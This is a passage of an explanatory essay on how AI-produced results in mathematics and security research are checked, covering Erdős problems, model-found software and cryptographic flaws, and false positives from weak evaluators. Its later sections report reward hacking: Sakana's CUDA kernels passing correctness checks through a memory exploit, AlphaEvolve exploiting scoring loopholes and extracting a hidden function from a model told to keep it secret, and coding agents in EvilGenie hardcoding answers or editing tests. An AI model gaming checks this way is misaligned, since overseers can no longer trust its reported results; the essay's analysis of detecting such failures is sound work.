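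The solution to Problem 1051 was the most substantial of the four new results, and mathematicians later extended it into a research paper with help from AI. Feng and colleagues say none of the four would merit a paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises.

Aletheia's solution to Problem 654 shows how simple a new result can be. The problem is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on a horizontal axis and half on a vertical one, in mirror-image pairs on either side of the crossing. Any point is equally far from both members of a pair on the other axis, so those n/2 points give only n/4 distances. The points on its own axis give at most n/2 − 1 more, so the total is below 3n/4. The points' distances from the crossing are powers of 2 on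 one axis and powers of 3 on the other, which prevents any four points from lying on a circle.

However, Erdős also asked the question with the extra condition that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia's construction puts half its points on one line, and the system's separate answer to this harder version was wrong. The researchers therefore count the problem as only partly solved.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

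Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers did not address the intended problem. Many were trivial because Aletheia had interpreted the question in a way that made it easy. The misreadings usually came from a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can mean either of two ways of combining sequences. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those explanations. Better prompts might have prevented many of the misreadings, though the agent could still have failed on the harder questions.

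Sometimes the problem statement was wrong. Problem 75 asks for an infinite graph with certain properties, and Aletheia answered it correctly by applying a theorem published in 2020. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had intended a different problem. Bloom had accurately copied the statement from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had left out a limit on the graph's size.

A formal proof doesn't remove this difficulty. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that an agent had resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine proofs belong to seven problems, of which only four are unambiguously resolved. The answer to Problem 741 depends on how "density" is defined. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, in both cases with a valid Lean proof, and it remains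 open under a third.

### Solutions that were already in print

A correct solution to the intended problem may already have been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on the site means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (Smithsonian Magazine).

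The mathematicians who did the work had described it more carefully than Weil. According to Scientific American, Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and it gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had joined OpenAI, then found solutions to nine more. *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, in eWeek, reports that Sellke wrote in his post that the ten problems were "listed as open", and that Weil posted his more dramatic version, since deleted, afterwards. Sawhney and Sellke's own account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists the achievement as locating previously published solutions.

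Finding existing solutions is useful, since mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved. The results are also easy to check, because a mathematician can read the paper. But Weil's post presented skill at searching the literature as skill at solving open problems.

Nine of Aletheia's 13 successes were on problems that already had published solutions. The agent cited a published solution for five of them. For the other four, it produced an argument, and people later found a solution in print. Feng and colleagues searched the agent's logs and saw no sign that it had copied these four, but its models might have absorbed the ideas in training. The researchers call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

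Old solutions can be hard to find. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't realise that they had solved an Erdős problem. For problem 397, Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and others later obtained the same one with GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős solutions of January 2026 as low-hanging fruit.

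Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and one of Feng's co-authors, made the same mistake in public. On Christmas morning 2025, he posted a GPT-5.2 proof for problem 333, saying it was probably the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. Within hours, another user of the site found that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

The number of new results in the Gemini study fell from nine to four as the researchers and outside experts found earlier solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports five, presumably from an earlier version of the Gemini paper. Feng and colleagues think people may have discovered even the remaining four before, without considering them worth publishing.

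### The cost in expert time

The Gemini study doesn't report how many hours the checking took, so any estimate of the effort is rough. Mathematicians had to look at 212 answers to find 13 that addressed the intended question. That is about 16 answers for each of the 13, and 53 for each new result.

A first group of reviewers, mostly without expertise in the relevant fields, reduced the 212 answers to 27, which specialists then studied. If a first reading took an hour and a close study, including the literature search, took ten, the total would be 212 + 270 = 482 hours. That would be 37 hours for each of the 13 successes and about 120 hours, or three working weeks, for each new result. The true figures could easily be several times higher or lower.

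On the same assumptions, a first reading of all 700 answers would have added 488 hours, so even an unreliable checker roughly halved the work. The checker could do little to help with what took Feng and colleagues the most effort, which was finding out whether a solution had already been published and whether it addressed the intended problem.

First Proof, a separate project, avoided the literature search by using research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published, but it still needed many people. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty referees in its second round assessed 39 AI submissions on ten problems, with two or three referees for each submission. That makes between 78 and 117 reports in total. Seven problems received at least one passing grade, so the round took 11 to 17 reports for every problem with a passing submission.

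### Harder problems during 2026

In January 2026 Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. They had noticed that the model made little progress when they told it the answer was unknown, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier. Price also had fresh copies of the chatbot check each proposed solution, a manual version of natural-language checking. The argument closely followed earlier human work.

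Then in May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's famous 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution used ideas from a distant field, and the mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Announcements like this one usually report successes and leave out the number of failures.

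Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures still open on the Erdős problems site. Bloom chose them from the hardest and most interesting, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

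The researchers also ran GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on most of the problems, with varying budgets and set-ups. Including the benchmark run, the results were:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

GPT-6 Astra's chance of success therefore varies by problem, and the 3% score isn't its chance on each one. It solves two of them reliably and three some of the time. Its success rate on the rest is probably low, but if it could solve a problem once in five attempts, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time. The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per solution. With all attempts included, the total was over $220,000 for five solutions, or more than $44,000 each.

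Problem 1, which dates from 1931, was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. The task is to choose n positive whole numbers so that every subset has a different sum, while keeping the largest number small. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) work. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. That success doesn't count towards the 3%, because it cost $405.

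The measured success rate on Erdős problems rose only slightly, from 0.6% for new results in the Gemini study to 3% on Bloom's list, but this may hide rapid progress because the problems on Bloom's list were far harder. Aletheia had tried everything marked open, including forgotten questions that the right expert could have answered easily, whereas Bloom deliberately picked problems that had resisted serious effort.

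Better models explain at least part of that progress. GPT-6 Astra succeeded ten times on problems 74 and 126, each time for less than $300, while the four other models solved neither problem under the same cost limit.

In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics, after trying about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems tried. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, often the easiest kind to check, and 42% come with a Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

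*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, reported that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. By December, these included some of the best-known problems in mathematics. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

The Gemini study of January 2026 found four new results in 700 problems. This was a fair measure of one agent, run for one week without the site's definitions, but not a lasting limit on what models could do. Within a year, later models had solved dozens of problems, though that tally is not a success rate because it leaves out the failed attempts.

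## Software and cryptographic flaws: rare finds confirmed by a test

Mathematicians had to read most of the proposed Erdős solutions to check them. A security flaw is often easier to check, because someone can run the software. If a model reports that a file crashes a video program, a researcher can open the file in a test copy of the program and see whether it crashes. If an attack on a cipher is fast enough to run, a researcher can also easily confirm it by picking a secret key at random and checking whether the attack recovers the key.

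Failed attempts also matter less here than in most work, because a serious flaw in widely used software puts everyone who runs it at risk, even if the first 999 attempts to find it failed.

### Heelan's 100 runs on Linux code

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes a 2025 experiment by the security researcher Sean Heelan with OpenAI's o3 model. Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in a part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that shares files over a network. To see whether o3 could find it too, Heelan ran the model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of the code. The model had no tools, so it could only read the code.

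o3 found the flaw in eight of 100 runs. At that rate, 36 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by chance about one time in five.

Heelan also counted 66 runs in which o3 reported no flaw and 28 false reports. With the eight correct reports, these figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off, but there were still three or four false reports for every correct one. Heelan knew which flaw to look for, but anyone else would have had to study about 36 reports to find the eight correct ones.

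Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times. It found the known flaw in only one run. While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw that was new to him and turned out to be real. A program that compared each report with the expected answer would have marked that run as a failure and discarded the most valuable result of the experiment.

No automatic test picked out the new flaw, and Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. o3's report of the new flaw also showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. Some of o3's earlier reports had explained why such a fix would fail, while others had made the same mistake. Heelan admits that, with so many false reports, he might not have read them closely enough to notice the problem.

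### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected companies and open-source developers access to it through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of running the model many times on widely used software. Unlike o3 in Heelan's experiment, Mythos Preview could run the software before reporting a flaw.

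| Software | Runs | Total cost | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | about 1,000 | under $20,000 | a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and several dozen others |
| FFmpeg, which many services use to process video | several hundred | about $10,000 | a 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones |

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Finding the flaw meant paying for the whole search, which also produced the other finds. If there were 40 finds in all, each cost about $500 on average.

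The researchers spread the 1,000 runs over different parts of the software, so most runs did not examine the code containing the flaw. The one success therefore doesn't give a single-attempt success rate for that code. The model might find the flaw in half of its attempts there, or it might have been lucky. Repeating the successful run would help settle this, but Carlini and colleagues report no such test.

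The researchers had found no false positives in FFmpeg by the time they published. Most of the flaws they describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and a standard tool detects these very reliably. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser with the help of such checks, and all 112 were real. The researchers chose memory errors partly because they are easy to confirm, so this record may not carry over to other kinds of flaw, such as one that lets the wrong person log in without crashing the program.

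A stronger model can also make a rare success common. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In another test, they ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels, roughly twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also reached the most severe level, full control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third level.

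### HAWK: sustained work by a team of agents

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000 in usage charges. For a small version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on larger keys remain impractical, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

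This was sustained work, unlike repeated sampling in most respects. Several agents running the same model worked together on one problem, while a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography gave occasional advice, mostly about project management. Two of the agents investigated the idea behind the attack. One gave up on it too early, and the other found a way to make it work. The second attempt therefore helped, but the two attempts were not independent because the agents were exchanging messages. Anthropic doesn't report how many similar projects failed, so a success rate can't be estimated from this one success.

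The agents confirmed the attack by running it from start to finish. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledges the weakness, and NIST, the US standards agency, records that the designers have withdrawn HAWK from the selection process.

A second result from the same project was much harder to check. Mythos Preview found an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far too slow to run, so nobody can test it on a real key. The model took about a week to find it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

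The first runs on AES found nothing, and the model wrote that the problem was too hard. A researcher replied that models tend not to try when they believe a problem is impossible. The model then set up a more ambitious search, and further messages kept it from switching to easier targets. The early failures were therefore poor evidence of what it could do, like AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets before it was given a hint.

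### Reports accumulate faster than fixes

As finding flaws gets cheaper, confirming and fixing them make up more of the total cost. Suppose the model runs cost $500 per flaw, and a specialist's time to confirm and report it costs $1,000. A new model that halves the search cost reduces the total by only a sixth, from $1,500 to $1,250, and the software's maintainers still have to write a fix.

A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far its models' finds in open-source software had got by 2 November 2026:

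| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

These stages don't form a single sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review. Outside firms had not yet reviewed almost 31,600 candidates, about five times as many as they had examined. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

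The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this doesn't mean that 94.2% of all candidates are new flaws in need of a fix. The firms gave priority to findings that looked serious, which may have been more or less reliable than the rest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure also includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix.

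Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a November review of the ledger's 7,349 entries by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 awaiting a report, 1,654 duplicates, and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn.

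VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since early September while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. This exaggerates the problem, because VulnCheck's count of 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed", whereas the dashboard's 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). An earlier VulnCheck review, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), gave the dashboard's figure in September as 421. Fixes by that measure therefore rose by 208 in two months, which is still very few beside 12,000 new candidates. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws.

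Anthropic defines a duplicate in its ledger as a flaw that its own models found more than once, so the duplicates don't show, as VulnCheck suggests, that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. A search with thousands of runs will find the easier flaws repeatedly, and somebody has to notice when two reports describe the same one. Other people do sometimes find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had already patched by then.

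In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to dashboard figures on a mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026). By November they had patched 12%, but the number still unpatched had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

How quickly flaws get fixed depends a lot on who has to fix them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly on their own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, but so far there is little sign of attackers using these flaws. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them.

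### When a real bug is not a security flaw

A test can show that a program misbehaves, but people still have to decide whether this puts anyone at risk. In November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received reports of 45 security flaws from Anthropic's scanning service. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
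| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The success rate is 91% if any real bug counts and 11% if only security flaws do. Stenberg, who leads the project, calls the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities. The curl team had also raised its threshold for what counts as a security flaw, so more of these reports would probably have qualified a year earlier. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. When VulnCheck published an interim count of 34 reports, the maintainers had confirmed six as security flaws, rejected 19 and not yet assessed nine.

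Judgements of severity vary too. In Carlini and colleagues' sample of 198 reports, outside experts hired by Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. Garrity found a much larger gap between the model's ratings and the maintainers'. Among flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers know better how people use their software, but they may have reasons to play down its flaws.

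The curl project also shows that a search can find few flaws when many remain. In May 2026, Mythos Preview's first search of curl led to five reports, and the maintainers confirmed one of them as a security flaw. A community effort then found 18 more, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. By November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 security flaws in curl that year.

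## When search finds loopholes in the evaluator

The curl maintainers could judge 45 reports by hand. A search that produces thousands or millions of candidates needs an automatic evaluator, and it keeps whatever that evaluator accepts. A wrong program may pass because the tests are too easy or because it exploits a bug in the testing code. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find such a program.

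### Why more samples don't help

Let p be the probability that a sample is right and f the probability that the evaluator accepts a wrong one. If the evaluator accepts every right sample, the share of accepted samples that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose p = 0.0001 and f = 0.001, so the evaluator rejects 99.9% of wrong answers. A million samples then contain about 100 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing ten million samples produces about ten times as many of each, and the share stays at 9%. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, f would have to fall to about one in 90,000, which is about a ninth of p.

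Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when a user draws N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the evaluator accepts a given sample, the chance of submitting a right answer is

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the evaluator accepts anything at all, and p/s is the share from the first formula. With the same p and f as before:

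| Samples | At least one is right | The submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

With 100 samples, the evaluator does almost as well as a perfect one. With 100,000, the samples almost certainly include a correct answer, but the user still submits a wrong one ten times out of eleven. The accuracy of majority voting also levels off as the number of samples grows, even though the chance that at least one is correct keeps rising.

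Many searches submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. Iyengar proves that, with enough samples, the result of such a search depends only on how reliable the highest scores are. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a real improvement, and one in a million exploits a bug that gives it an impossibly high score. A search with 10,000 samples has a 1% chance of hitting the bug. A search with ten million will almost certainly hit it and submit a wrong answer, even though it has found about 10,000 real improvements.

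Evolutionary search makes this worse because it builds on its high scorers. Once one program exploits a bug, its score puts it into later prompts, and the model writes variations that may keep the exploit. False positives can then go from one in a million programs to most of the new ones. FunSearch's islands would slow the spread, but only until a restart copied the exploit to another island.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

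In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up AI software. It converted code from PyTorch, a standard AI library, into CUDA kernels, low-level programs for Nvidia's chips. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch (Hackster, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

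Within days, people who tried the kernels found the speedups were not real. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer blamed a subtle bug in the code.

An evaluator for kernels has to check that the output is correct and measure how long the kernel takes. The faulty kernels reused memory that still held earlier results. If that memory already contains the right answer, a kernel can return it without doing the calculation. The output then passes the correctness check, and the measured time is close to zero, which a kernel that does the calculation can't match.

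On 22 February Sakana acknowledged the problem in a post that Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. Sakana credited a reader, main_horse, with finding that the system had "cheated", and said that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It added that evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". According to Hackster, Sakana also admitted that the system might still be cheating on its benchmarks. Outsiders could test the kernels because Sakana had put them online.

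Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, wrote that the system had in effect graded its own work, but still expected AI-written kernels to be widely used by the end of the year. Three months later, AlphaEvolve's attention kernel showed that the general idea was sound, with a 32% gain that was much more believable than a hundredfold one.

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats it as a central problem for systems that repeatedly rewrite code, and examines thousands of runs in which agents optimised kernels and other algorithms. The agents could see only a score that took little compute to calculate, while the researchers also tested the code on tasks the agents never saw.

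### The "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics and call it a "cheating phenomenon". It often arose when a condition was supposed to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it at only a limited number of points.

One of their problems concerns triangles in networks. A network's edge density is the share of pairs of points that are linked. Its triangle density is the share of groups of three points that are all linked to each other. The aim is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. Mathematicians already knew the answer, which is a curve.

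AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangle density against edge density. The researchers joined neighbouring points with straight lines and used the area underneath as the score, where smaller was better.

The mistake was to use straight lines between points on the true curve. Parts of the curve arch upwards, so a straight line can pass below it, through values that no network can reach. For example, a network can link half of all pairs of nodes without forming any triangles if it has two equal groups and links only nodes in different groups. With three equal groups, it links two-thirds of all pairs and has a triangle density of 2/9. Halfway between these two edge densities, at 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119.

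AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of these arches as possible, and it scored better than the true optimum. The researchers spotted the mistake because they knew the right answer, but on an unsolved problem they could have taken such a score for a new record.

They fixed the evaluator using two facts: removing links never raises the triangle density, and adding links raises it by at most three times the increase in edge density. From each point they drew a flat line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. With only the two networks above, this method gives 0.222 at an edge density of 7/12, which is too high. Adding more networks lowers the value towards 0.119 but can never take it below that. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

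On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated areas under it numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates to get an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but some questions led it to write out the formula, for example by replying that it was easy to tell whether 1/(x+6) is periodic. The best programs got the model to reveal the function as quickly as possible. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" closed the loophole, but many of its answers were wrong, especially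 on harder questions.

### Weaker models, stronger models and false positives

A wrong answer can pass a weak test without exploiting a bug. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early systematic account of how such false positives limit repeated sampling. They used the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, as the evaluator. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

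One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number, so it would return 2.5 as 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, which limits the accuracy these models can reach through repeated sampling. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, and a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, no number of extra samples will let the weak model match the strong one.

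Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a user should stop sampling if accepting a wrong program does harm. Their model has easy and hard tasks, with figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. A sample is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. These figures give:

| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that a program accepted now is right |
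|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |

On any one task, the share of accepted programs that are right stays the same however long the user samples. Across the whole set of tasks here, that share falls with later attempts because the first attempt solves most of the easy tasks, leaving mostly hard ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt is harmful on average, even if computing is free.

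In the actual data, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. In other settings it was often below ten, and sometimes zero. But false positives increased much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could make far more attempts worthwhile, especially when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

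Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, and Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false positives. Their limit on the number of attempts therefore applies to weak evaluators, not to search in general.

In a paper published two years later, Iyengar seems to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed tests more often. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues and uses the samples they released.

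The results don't conflict, because the two papers calculate different percentages. Stroebl and colleagues take the programs that passed and ask how many are wrong. Iyengar takes the wrong programs and asks how many passed. An example with made-up numbers shows how a strong model can do better on the first measure and worse on the second:

| Out of 1,000 samples | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
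| Right | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong | 800 | 100 |
| Wrong but accepted | 16 | 30 |
| Share of wrong samples accepted | 2% | 30% |
| Share of accepted samples that are wrong | 7% | 3% |

The strong model's incorrect programs are harder to catch, probably because they are closer to correct and fail only in unusual cases. But it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

This advantage can disappear on very hard problems, where even a strong model is rarely right. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator accepts 1.5% of its wrong answers, about 6% of the accepted answers are right. If the evaluator accepts 31% of them, only about 0.3% of the accepted answers are right. Rates measured on short Python tasks may not apply to research problems, but a test that was good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor.

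Iyengar found that the effect is easier to correct when the evaluator gives a score instead of a pass or fail. When both models had the same pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than from an 8-billion-parameter one. That number fell to 9 when Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed. Iyengar therefore recommends remeasuring an evaluator's error rates whenever the generator changes.

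### Exact arithmetic and cautious scoring

Computers usually store numbers to a limited precision, and a search can exploit the rounding errors. Exact arithmetic with whole numbers and fractions avoids these errors but is slower. For one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator with ordinary rounding, which they call "leaky", and a more reliable one that used exact fractions.

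Exact arithmetic can also narrow the search. In a problem about how many times points and lines can meet, rounding makes it impossible to be sure that a point lies exactly on a line. The researchers therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, which rules out some arrangements that might have been better. Exact arithmetic also doesn't help when the formula is wrong. The triangle evaluator would have had the same loophole with perfect precision, because its mistake was to use straight lines.

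The repair to that evaluator suggests a more general remedy, designing the score so that any error makes a candidate look worse than it is. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor. They divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, which is below their best estimate of 1.84 but still above their estimates for the two earlier designs, about 1.74 and 1.77.

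A stricter evaluator will also reject some right answers, but a search can make up for that with more samples. If a stricter test in the first example rejected half of the right answers and lowered f from 0.001 to 0.00001, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 9% to 83%, and the user would need about twice as many samples to find a right answer.

Strict screening can lower the success rate when an agent gets only one attempt. Iyengar analysed a programming agent that solved 32.5% of a set of software issues on its first try. When a language model screened the agent's work and rejected anything it rated below 0.5, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the screening rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

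### Held-out tests and independent evaluators

Held-out tests, which play no part in the search, can reveal that a program works only on the cases used to score it. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one uncovered square in each row and column. They told it to find a method for every n but scored its programs only on perfect squares, such as 36. The best programs were optimal for those sizes but inconsistent for others.

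Sometimes no held-out test can be large enough. Another problem asks how few distinct sums and distinct products a set of numbers can have at the same time as the set grows without limit. AlphaEvolve found examples that seemed to beat the best known growth rate, using arithmetic that wraps around at primes near a billion. The researchers concluded that this happened because the sets were small. The advantage probably depends on log log N, where N is the size of the set. This is about 2.3 for a set of 30,000 numbers and only 5.4 for a set of 10^100, so no computer could test a set large enough for the advantage to disappear.

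Held-out tests also stop being held out once people use them to choose between candidates. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated openly in some cases. A language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

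A second evaluator can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose p = 0.0001 and each evaluator accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. If their errors are independent, only one wrong answer in a million passes both, and 99% of the answers that pass both are right. But if half of the wrong answers that pass the first also pass the second, that share falls to 17%.

Language-model judges often share mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, and the verdicts of eight judge models. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points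 with 64 samples. So whether more judges help depends on the task, and a user has to measure this on problems with known answers.

### Formal proof of the wrong statement

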